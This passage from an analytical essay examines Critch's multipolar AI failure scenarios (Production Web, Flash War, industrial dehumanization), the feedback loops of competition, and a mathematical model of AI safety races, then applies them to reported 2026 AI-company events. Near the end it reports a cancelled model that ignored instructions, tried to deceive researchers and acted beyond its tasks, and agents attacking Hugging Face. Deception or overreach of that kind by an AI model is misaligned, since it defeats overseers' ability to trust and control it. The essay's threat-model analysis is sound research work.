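Version 1d also depends more than the others on what particular agents are willing to do. The companies in 1a mainly trade with each other and sell cheap goods, whereas the DAOs in 1d manipulate the news, buy off homeowners and threaten heads of state. Three rival DAOs also agree to divide up the planet peacefully, so only the humans fail to coordinate.

### Flash War and the slow war

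In Flash War, Country A and Country B each develop AI to monitor foreign weapons, such as nuclear arsenals or fleets of lethal autonomous weapons. Each hopes to deter the other from attacking. Critch gives two versions:

- In version 1a, each country configures its system to respond to any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and the enemy's allies. One day Country A's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone.
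- In version 1b, humans watch the system's output, under public instructions to annihilate the enemy if it attacks. Country A's system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, and the resulting war kills everyone.

The versions differ in whether machines or people retaliate. Critch identifies the same RAAP in both, "the deterrence of major threats with major threats". He accepts that one could also call these wars accidents, and that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. But a false alarm would do far less damage without this deterrence, so he counts it as an essential cause too. He suggests that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call this a structural risk, because the two countries distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate.

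Applying the definition of a RAAP requires treating the deterrent stand-off and the war separately. The stand-off could survive many ordinary disturbances, such as a change of government or a new generation of missiles, but the war requires a malfunction, which becomes likely only if the stand-off lasts. If each year brought an independent 1% chance of a false alarm that led to retaliation, the chance of war over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

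Version 1b also depends on the humans following their instructions, which people don't always do. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. Someone like Petrov on the team in 1b might therefore prevent the war. The story is agnostic about who is on duty only as long as that person is obedient.

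Critch's slow war is a single example rather than a full story. In a world war, each side reluctantly keeps building more lethal robots to target the other's citizens and leaders, and casualties gradually reduce both populations until nobody is left. He thinks a slow war offers more opportunities for someone to propose peace, which might make extinction less likely than in a flash war, but he doesn't think this makes a slow war safe.

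### What varies and what stays fixed

| Story | What changes | Pace | What the actors seek | Why nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production Web 1a | Software replaces managers first, and companies leave the banks | Years | Production | Regulators lose track, then people depend on the web |
| Production Web 1b | Software replaces engineers first | Years | Production | As in 1a |
| Production Web 1c | Banks automate and regulators demand reports | Years | Production for companies, growth for countries | Countries relax their rules, and a shutdown would mean civil war |
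| Production Web 1d | DAOs arrange the deals | About two years | Production and exchange | The public is pleased and governments are slow |
| Flash War 1a | Machines retaliate | Fast | Deterrence | Retaliation is automatic |
| Flash War 1b | Humans retaliate | Fast | Deterrence | The humans have public instructions to retaliate |
| Slow war | Both sides keep adding robots | Slow | Military advantage | Each side keeps building because the other does |

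The stories vary the order of events, their speed and the institutions involved, but in every row the actors seek some advantage over each other or protection from each other, and they can't agree to stop in time. The stories therefore illustrate reassignment much better than replacement. Flash War swaps people for machines, but both carry out the same policy of annihilation, and the DAOs in 1d pursue roughly the same goals as the companies in 1a.

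A tougher test would put agents with different aims into the roles, such as owners who accept lower profits or a government that refuses to threaten annihilation. Version 1c comes closest because it includes strict countries, but Critch has them give in or decline. That result is plausible, but he chose it. A story can show that an outcome is possible and make the steps towards it easier to examine, but it can't show how often the outcome would follow if different people were in charge.

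A reviewer who admired Critch's post found a similar weakness in its economics. Almost all the scenarios assume that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. In practice, the reviewer noted, big companies may go a long time without needing to be efficient, and customers may object to automation. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors. But they at least affect how fast the stories unfold, which matters because a regulator who can't keep up with a five-year transformation might keep up with a fifty-year one.

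### Two explanations of the same ending

Critch offers two explanations of what happened if version 1a, 1b or 1c came true. In the agent-focused explanation, the combined behaviour of many agents destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant role and none primarily responsible. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually excluded humans from controlling the world and eventually from existing.

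The two explanations describe the same events, and neither involves a villain. One suggests making agents care more about human survival, and the other suggests weakening competitive pressure. Critch would pair weaker pressure with ways of interacting that are demonstrably more cooperative, though he acknowledges that this approach needs work. Someone would have to determine how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry and what evidence would convince the people involved that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

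List and Spiekermann's test, which looks for whatever made a difference to the outcome, suggests how to choose between the explanations in a real case. A single company explains little if the web would have formed without it, and competition explains a lot if the web would not have formed under weaker competition. Critch's stories can't settle either question because they don't include a world with weaker competition.

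### A closed loop of industries

Two years later, Critch retold the story with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist also at Berkeley. Their paper *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) covers the risks AI poses to whole societies, and they present the story there as an example of harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible. They also draw a diagram of a "self-contained production web", in which a few fully automated industries supply each other and need nothing from anyone else.

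Companies usually need humans as workers and customers. If a mine sells ore to a steelmaker, the steelmaker sells beams to a builder, the builder puts up a power station, and the power station runs the mine, all four can do business without selling anything to a person. If machines also do the work, the companies don't need humans as workers either. Human welfare then no longer affects their income, even if their rules and objectives stay the same.

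Such a loop has to produce at least as much as it consumes. Suppose automated industries use 80 tonnes of steel, and similar shares of everything else they make, for every 100 tonnes they produce. They can sell the remaining 20 tonnes to people or use it to expand. If they used 120 tonnes, they would need outside supplies and the loop wouldn't be closed. It also wouldn't be closed if it needed an essential input that only humans could provide. Critch and Russell call their diagram hypothetical and don't estimate any of these quantities.

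Three comparisons are meant to make the idea less strange. Algal blooms live on sunlight and materials from the sea without human involvement, and sometimes produce toxins that harm swimmers. Ants that feed on acacia trees eventually lose the ability to digest other food, and protect the trees they depend on. Humans built the fossil fuel industry, yet find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate. The fossil fuel comparison supports the claim that a harmful industry can resist control, but it is weaker evidence that an industry can run as a closed loop without people, since people still buy the fuel and many would suffer if the industry stopped tomorrow.

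In the retelling, the average quality of life improves in almost every country while companies automate. Some companies idealistically insist on keeping human workers, but they can't match their competitors' prices and quickly fall behind. Competition thus removes agents with different aims, which most of the 2021 versions lack. Critch and Russell also replace the companies' objective of "maximizing production" with an amorphous mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders.

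Critch and Russell sum up the story in four steps:

1. AI spreads while it benefits its users.
2. Humans gradually hand over control, because institutions face pressure to work faster and to deal with partners that are also fully automated.
3. Humans can't agree when, or by how much, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the loop has closed, the companies in it have no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being, and eventually they do harm.

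The pressure in the second step grows as more companies give in to it. A company gains little from instant replies if nine of its ten suppliers take two days to answer, but much more if nine answer instantly. The 2023 version differs most from its predecessor in the next step. In the best case, people eventually organise a shutdown, though this brings decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst case, they fight the companies or die out before they can mount a coordinated defence. Critch and Russell thus made the failure to agree a matter of degree, whereas the 2021 versions had assumed that it would last until the end.

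They placed a smaller story next to this one. A free algorithm predicts whether a person is likely to be arrested within a year, and employers use it to screen applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find jobs, and some begin to steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm and investigate more unemployed people, and the resulting arrests make its predictions look accurate. Many different employers and police forces could produce this result, provided that they trust the algorithm, and it requires no robots or closed economy.

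Critch and Russell mostly propose public oversight. They want regulators to treat algorithms somewhat like food and drugs, and one or more institutions to monitor how algorithms interact around the world. As part of this monitoring, the institutions would assess whether humanity could still shut down or redirect what Critch and Russell call the algorithmic economy. They think auditing companies one at a time wouldn't be enough, because there may be no single company that is responsible for the harmful pattern or even able to notice it.

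### Extinction by industrial dehumanization

In October 2024 Critch gave the process a new name and put numbers on it. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, estimated an 85% chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most intellectual work, and gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before the end of 2029. The 85% has two parts:

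- He gave a 35% chance that humans lose control of one of the first AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. Four-fifths of this, or 28%, fell between the time of writing and 2030, with all humans dead before 2040.
- He gave an additional 50% chance that humans gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI after that, and die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these. Four-fifths of this, or 40%, fell between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

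These figures come from the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post. Another copy of the passage gives 44% instead of 40%, but 80% of 50% is 40%.

Critch calls the gradual process "extinction by industrial dehumanization". He divides industry into a machine economy, which includes mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, and a human economy, which includes healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. He forecasts that the machine economy will thrive while the human economy declines. This is recognisably the production web story, but Critch now names the industries that would shrink.

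Critch's figures imply that humanity would have about a 77% chance of dying out even if the first AGI systems stayed under control. He added the 50% for industrial dehumanization to the 35% for early loss of control, so the 50 points fall within the remaining 65. Removing only the early loss-of-control risk would raise the chance of survival from 15% to about 23%. Removing only industrial dehumanization, the slow, many-sided kind of failure, would raise it to 65%.

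Critch offers little to help others check his numbers. He says his forecast of when AGI will arrive reflects years of study and private forecasting practice that he can't convey briefly in a post, and that he doesn't expect debate to change it. His basis for the probability of dehumanization is more specific, but it also relies heavily on personal experience.

That basis is what he calls successionism, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. Critch expected 1–10% of humans to willingly tolerate a dehumanized economy and gain power by doing so, until they died too. He had met AI developers who seemed to feel this way, and guessed from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that they made up more than 1%, and perhaps as much as 10%, of the profession. Some of these developers thought humanity didn't deserve to survive.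 He also counted people who cared more about their own goals than about humanity, and people fixated on short-term aims.

This makes the 2024 account less agent-agnostic than the 2021 stories, because Critch now expects extinction because of the attitudes of some of the people involved. As in the brick market, it doesn't matter who holds these attitudes, as long as somebody does. The wide definition makes the two accounts somewhat more alike, because it includes ordinary selfishness and short-sightedness, which are common and which the 2021 stories arguably relied on already.

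Critch argued that making AI systems obedient would not prevent this outcome, because they would also obey successionists. He recommended permanent global coordination to protect industries that serve humans, with humanity acting as a special interest group that influences regulation. He was most enthusiastic about healthcare, partly because he thought one country's progress there would alarm its rivals less than progress in weapons or propaganda. He had also co-founded a healthcare company, and he wrote the post partly to explain why. His plan requires humans to keep enough economic and political power to defend those industries. Humans lose that power in his stories, so the plan would have to work before that happens.

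### The 2025 retelling

The most recent restatement appears to be *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Critch wrote with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. The paper uses "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans, and offers a set of answers to people who ask how AI could possibly cause it. It doesn't use the term RAAP.

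One of their scenarios ends the same way as the Production Web but gets there by a more political route. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and people come to see them as friends. Some jurisdictions grant robots legal rights, and by 2030 unionised robots work as legal persons. They become the world's main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pays better than growing food. Most people starve, or die of pollution and other side effects. Some protest violently, and the machines kill them as pests, although nobody in the scenario set out to exterminate humanity.

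The robots' purchases and votes help explain who the web's customers would be once humans stopped mattering, and why elected governments would keep tolerating it. The earlier versions say little about either. This scenario is also more concrete about how people die, because farmland has a price and its owner can compare the income from wheat with the income from electricity. However, it needs many legislatures to give robots rights, and each could refuse.

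Another scenario in the same paper resembles Flash War. Automation makes countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from fighting. Drone fleets take over most military decisions, and leaders show toughness in negotiations by programming "red lines" into them. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones attack automatically, which crosses another line and provokes a larger response. Leaders who want to stop this face practical difficulties and look weak to their voters. The fleets can keep fighting even as the people they were meant to protect die out.

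Unlike Flash War, this version can happen even if every system works exactly as its owner instructed, so better detectors would help much less. The obvious remedies would be looser red lines or a way for leaders to call off an attack together. Critch and Tsimerman offer no solutions and give no probabilities for their scenarios, so the figures from Critch (2024) seem to be the latest he has published for this kind of extinction.

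## How competition could keep such a process going

The processes in Critch's stories would have to continue despite obstacles such as a cautious board or a company that refuses to automate. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he argues that a robust agent-agnostic process probably keeps working because of some kind of control loop, meaning feedback that corrects departures from a course. He also thinks Zwetsloot and Dafoe's earlier writing on structural risk paid too little attention to such loops.

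A thermostat is a simple example of a feedback loop. If somebody opens a window, the room cools, the thermostat turns on the heating, and the room warms up again. In the Production Web, Critch treats competitive pressure as such a loop. Companies may automate managers before or after engineers, but as long as either job slows them down, the pressure to automate it remains. Someone who has found such a loop can predict that machines will replace people without knowing which company will do it.

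Critch is right to say "probably", because a process can be robust without correcting anything. With enough agents, some will almost certainly do what the process requires, as in the market with a hundred brickmakers. A loop matters when agents must return to a course they have left, as the distracted walker does on the way to the restaurant.

A loop can run without rivals. Critch mentions tightly coupled systems, an idea the sociologist Charles Perrow popularized in *Normal Accidents*. The parts of such a system depend so closely on each other that a fault in one quickly affects the rest. Engineers often fix a problem by coupling the parts even more tightly, which creates the need for more fixes.

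Competition also differs from a thermostat in having no fixed target. Each company has to keep up with its rivals, whose pace depends on the same pressure. If one speeds up, the others have to follow. If they all slowed down together, none would fall behind until one sped up again, but competition would give each of them a reason to do so.

### Selection, imitation and orders

Saying that companies automate because automation keeps them ahead explains a practice by its effects. Philosophers call this a functional explanation. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster attacked careless versions used by Marxists, who argued that an institution persisted because it served capitalists' interests. Elster accepted functional explanation in biology, where natural selection explains how a useful trait spreads. He wanted social scientists who used it to name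 the feedback by which an institution's benefits keep it in place.

Elster also complained that these Marxists switched between the short and long run to suit their theory. They said that the function of a government policy that helped capitalists was to help them, and that a policy that hurt capitalists protected capitalism in the long run, so no policy could count against the theory. Explaining everything AI companies do by competition risks the same mistake, by treating a new model as an attempt to compete and a pause as a smarter way of competing.

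The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marxist functional explanation against Elster, arguing that one can explain something by its tendency to have a certain kind of effect. Schwartz (1993), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's demand for mechanisms is a better basis for defending functional explanation than Cohen's reliance on laws. If Schwartz is right, the way to defend Critch's claim is to describe the feedback in detail. Competition could supply that feedback through selection, imitation or orders.

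Through selection, faster companies grow at the expense of slower ones. Suppose an industry starts with equal numbers of fast and slow companies, all the same size. The fast ones double in size every year and the slow ones grow by half. After five years the fast companies make up 81% of the industry, even though no company has changed how it works.

Slow companies can become fast by imitating fast ones. If one in five of the remaining slow companies does this each year, only about a third of the original slow companies will still be slow after five years, and none will have had to close. Companies can also copy the wrong thing. If the leader has the best engineers and has also fired its safety staff, its rivals may fire their own safety staff and gain nothing.

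In the comments under his post, Critch described an automated chief executive that regularly checks with its company's board that it is doing what the directors want. The directors decide that these meetings make the company sluggish and tell the chief executive to act without them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Boards at other companies do the same, and each would like the others to stop, but nobody arranges for them all to do so.

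| Loop | What happens to a slow company | What the loop needs | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | It shrinks or closes | Customers or investors who move to faster companies | Reserves, subsidies, loyal customers |
| Imitation | It copies a faster rival | Methods that outsiders can see and copy | Secrecy, patents, accidents at the rival |
| Orders | Its leaders tell staff or software to hurry | Leaders who are afraid of falling behind | A limit on everyone's speed, or leaders who would accept a smaller company |

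Directors' orders can keep the process going before any company has lost a customer, because directors act on what they expect, even when they are wrong about their rivals. But this loop depends most on who is in charge, since a director who would rather run a small, careful company will not give the order. Once some companies are faster than others, selection depends least on anyone's attitudes, so the claim that a process would continue if its agents were replaced is strongest where selection is strong.

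### How quickly the careful lose ground

In his comments on Critch's post, Christiano doubted that selection would be strong enough. He gave the example of an economy where the average owner reinvests 99% of their income and one owner reinvests 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that one owner's share of the world would have fallen by about half.

The loss is actually smaller if wealth grows in proportion to savings. Let *r* be the return on investment, which is the same for everyone. The average owner's wealth grows at the rate 0.99*r* and the big spender's at 0.95*r*. When the economy has grown by a factor *G*, the big spender's wealth has grown by *G* to the power 0.95/0.99, so the owner's share of the total has changed by the factor

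*G*^(0.95/0.99 − 1).

For *G* = 10,000 this is about 0.69, a fall of 31%. The share wouldn't halve until the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. Christiano's case is therefore stronger than his rough figure suggests. The owner who saves 95% also ends up nearly 6,900 times as rich as before.

How long the growth takes makes no difference to the share. At 3% a year, 10,000-fold growth takes about 310 years. If the economy doubled every year it would take a little over 13. What matters is how much slower than average the careful owner's wealth grows:

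| Owner's growth rate compared with the average | Share left after 100-fold growth | Share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 83% | 69% |
| 90% | 63% | 40% |
| 80% | 40% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

Critch accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run. But he expected entities that cared only about power to outcompete the rest quickly in the early years of a multipolar take-off, which would put careful entities in one of the table's lower rows for a while. Neither he nor Christiano offered measurements of this disadvantage, and their disagreement depends heavily on its size.

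Christiano's calculation is about owners, while selection in the brick market acts on firms. A brickmaking firm whose costs are slightly above the market price can lose every customer, but its owner can sell the business, invest the money in the winning firm, and keep most of her influence. Competition could therefore eliminate every careful company in an industry without doing much harm to the people who wanted the companies to be careful, if they remain free to spend their profits as they like.

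The calculation also assumes that owners keep what they have. Christiano pointed out that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this kind of competition moves the other way. To him, Critch's story seemed to need low-tax countries to win out, which he thought would happen even more slowly. A group that still has 69% of its original share could also lose all of it to an army, and Christiano considered war and insecure property rights more obvious dangers.

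### The subculture that rivals copy

Critch replied with a story about two competing cultures, A and B, which both have transformative AI and both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture A′ comes to care more about efficient business than about those values. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B agree on rules against it. A′ gradually dominates public discussion in A and makes A more productive, for instance by building fully automated companies. Each advantage is too small to alarm a regulator, but they add up until A threatens B. By then A's leaders are too weak to suppress A′, so B lets a similar subculture grow within B.

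Christiano asked why A′ would win. People who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future, so it isn't obvious why people who want power for its own sake would do better.

Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence will often be to invest in A′ or copy it. In this version of the imitation loop, B copies A′ to defend its own values, but each copy adds another organisation that works like A′. These organisations have many chances to cooperate because they all want the same simple thing. Critch relied on a suggestion by fellow LessWrong writer Wei Dai that groups with uniform values may outcompete groups with mixed values because they coordinate more easily.

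Christiano agreed that A′ would have an advantage once everyone was copying it, but he saw no reason for the copying to start. He also thought that the firms in the Production Web lack the uniform values, because they compete for profit. If widget makers in the United States and China all cared about making as many widgets as possible, they could make more by sharing what they know. But an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them, so selection would remove the firms that cooperate as Critch's argument requires. The American public would also want the firm to sell its methods.

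Critch replied that two monopolies could well agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. He thought that the parts of each institution that were best at making such deals would grow, and that these parts would care less about human survival than the institution as a whole. This explains some cooperation between rivals, but it doesn't quite answer Christiano, since ordinary profit-seeking firms also make deals that benefit both sides. Critch said he would try to clear up the confusion in another post, and the exchange ended without agreement.

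The subculture argument is most convincing when a group has an advantage that others can copy, such as a cheaper production method that happens to leave people out. In Critch's story, A′ gains such an advantage by automating its companies. The aims of A′ matter less than the method, because B would have reason to adopt the method even if A′ had the kindest motives. A story that relies on the method is more agent-agnostic than Critch's, and it avoids Christiano's question about why people who love power should be better at getting it.

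### Companies that can afford to be slow

A reviewer of Critch's post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for years. Suppose a brickmaker loses a cent on every brick because it won't buy machines. If it sells ten million bricks a year, it loses $100,000 a year, so $2 million in reserve would last twenty years. Patents, loyal customers or a government contract could keep it going even longer.

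Financial slack weakens selection more than it weakens the other loops. A company with large reserves may still copy a rival, and its directors may still tell it to move faster because they want to lead the industry. A company that doesn't need to make a profit this year can spend the money on safety or on racing faster than its customers would pay for.

Slack therefore slows Critch's process more than it redirects it, though a slow process also meets more disturbances on the way.

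### The race between AI companies

Critch calls the race to the bottom on safety standards among AI companies a RAAP, because any company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. He also mentions later policy research by Hunt (2020), who stressed that some industries have raced to the top or the middle, and that competition is likely to work differently across industries.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, giving them several chances to revise their answers after seeing other people's. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics over the next five years at 16.6% if organisations and governments continued their current practices. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so it includes events much milder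 than extinction. When the experts assumed pragmatic safety measures, competitive dynamics was no longer among the risks above 10%. They seem to have thought that fairly ordinary measures could weaken competitive pressures, though Saeri and colleagues stress that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described such a race mathematically, and a journal published the paper in 2016. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution costs it some speed. The payoffs are as follows:

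- With probability *s* the winner's AI works. The winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*.
- With probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster, and every team gets 0.

The variable *e* measures the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The variable μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

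Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

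*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risks, and the most capable team always wins. If the teams know one another's capabilities, safety depends on the best team's lead Δ over the second. The second team could win by setting its safety Δ below the leader's safety *s*, which would be worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to try as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level and takes few precautions when its lead is small.

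For μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. The risk also falls as μ rises, because taking risks then gains a team less. The one exception to the effect of more teams is that they lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, because it is then less likely that all of them are weak. With *e* = 0.5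 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

The loop in this model is a form of orders. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the equilibrium by repeatedly cutting safety slightly in response to one another, which they call a ratchet. No team goes out of business or copies a better method.

The model is agent-agnostic only in the sense that the chance of disaster stays the same if two teams swap capabilities. The outcome still depends on who is racing, because enmity describes what the teams want. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, halving the enmity takes the risk from 50% to zero. Replacing the people in charge with people who mind losing less would therefore change the outcome a great deal, even under the same rules.

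Two assumptions may make the race in the model more dangerous than a real one. The model has a single finish line, so no team can learn from a rival's accident partway through, and it assumes that every precaution lowers a team's score. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that a team may need its AI to be safe in some respects for it to work at all. If so, the first increases in *s* would raise a team's score, and even a ruthless team would take those precautions.

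### What the companies did in 2026

The race between OpenAI and Anthropic offers some evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires before developing stronger models. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's result that, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety grows with its lead.

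However, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. People were already discussing "pacing the frontier", also the title of an open letter in July.

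On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) cautioned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

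Later that month OpenAI again paused training for its most capable systems and cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

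OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), this was nearly two months after the cancellation and days before Anthropic's stock market listing, and OpenAI had resumed training only after cutting its models off from the internet. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The company responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

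On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported him saying that no incident had caused the delay. The company wanted better safeguards first and was moving dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

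Some of these events fit a process that doesn't depend on who runs the companies. In the February rewrite, a company that had promised to pause on its own gave up that promise, explicitly citing competitors. The November release also fits, though OpenAI could say that it had fixed the problem. The companies' shared calls for regulation are harder to classify. Leaders with very different personalities took the same position within hours, as one would expect if their place in the race explained it. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) offers the explanation that they don't trust themselves or each other to control what they are building in an open race. But David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

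A longer Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, adds another motive. The journalist Reed Albergotti argued that slower development suits the companies, because each stronger model costs more and investors can more easily see how the companies will make a profit. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown, and his company earns less if the AI companies build less. These explanations all imply that different people in the same jobs would have said much the same, but they give different reasons.

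Three events fit badly with a loop that corrects every company that slows down:

- Anthropic delayed its own training without an incident or any law that required it to.
- OpenAI cancelled a release that it expected to be a major improvement, although some of its reasons were about the quality of the product. A model that ignores instructions is also hard to sell, as the LessWrong commenter's objection would suggest.
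- OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators. Here imitation spread a precaution, which is closer to the races to the top that Hunt described.

A defender of the loop could reply that the pauses were short and that both companies were soon training again or planning to. Elster's complaint applies to this reply unless the defender says beforehand what would count against it. The delay until January is a fair test. If Anthropic restarts before meeting its own safety targets because a rival has pulled ahead, the loop has worked. If it stays paused while rivals advance, either the loop is weaker or the company's leaders matter more than Critch believes. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't obviously punish the delay. But on the same day a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index, and six weeks is a short time.

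These events also can't show what would happen if the leaders were replaced. The companies that endorsed a slowdown in September were all run by people willing to say publicly that AI could be dangerous. Nobody has observed the same race with leaders who were indifferent to that danger, or with leaders who would rather close their company than continue. According to Axios, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Employees who could leave for a more careful rival, or refuse to work, would create a feedback loop that slows the race.

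In the autumn, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved and asked other companies to do the same, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI suggested using it to pace development. Companies already have some idea of their own capabilities, so publishing the figures would take them from the model's private case towards its public one. That lowers the risk if enmity is moderate, from 56% to 42% for two teams in the table, but raises it from 33% to 42% with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. The model leaves out the proposal's main purpose, which is to let companies check that others are keeping to a shared limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes the figures hard to compare.

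Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams build trust, merge, or agree to move away from the equilibrium together. In 2026 the law made such an agreement difficult, because a joint slowdown by competitors could count as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. Amodei asked Congress for rules for every company near the frontier, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. By 2 December, eleven weeks after his first essay, Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

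## Markets when the traders are replaced

Economists can rerun a small market in a laboratory with the same rules but different participants and measure what changes. The experiments below were not designed to test RAAPs, and the outcomes measured, such as prices and gains from trade, are far from human extinction. But the experiments come closer than Critch's stories to testing replacement, in which agents of a different kind take over the roles, and not just reassignment of roles among the same agents.

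### Random bidders against business students

In a double auction, buyers announce bids and sellers announce asking prices, and everyone sees both. When a bid reaches the lowest asking price, those two people trade. Most large financial exchanges work this way. In the laboratory, the experimenter privately tells each buyer what the good is worth to her and each seller what it will cost him to supply. A buyer who values the good at $3 and pays $2 earns $1.

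The economist Vernon Smith made these experiments famous in 1962. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reuses one of his designs, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers who each want to trade one unit. The buyers' values and the sellers' costs both run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2.00, the competitive equilibrium price, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade. If those twelve trade with each other, their gains add up to $7.50, the most this market can produce. Allocative efficiency is the share of that maximum that the traders obtain. It could easily be low. For example, it would be zero if all 22 people traded, because the buyers' values and the sellers' costs have the same sum.

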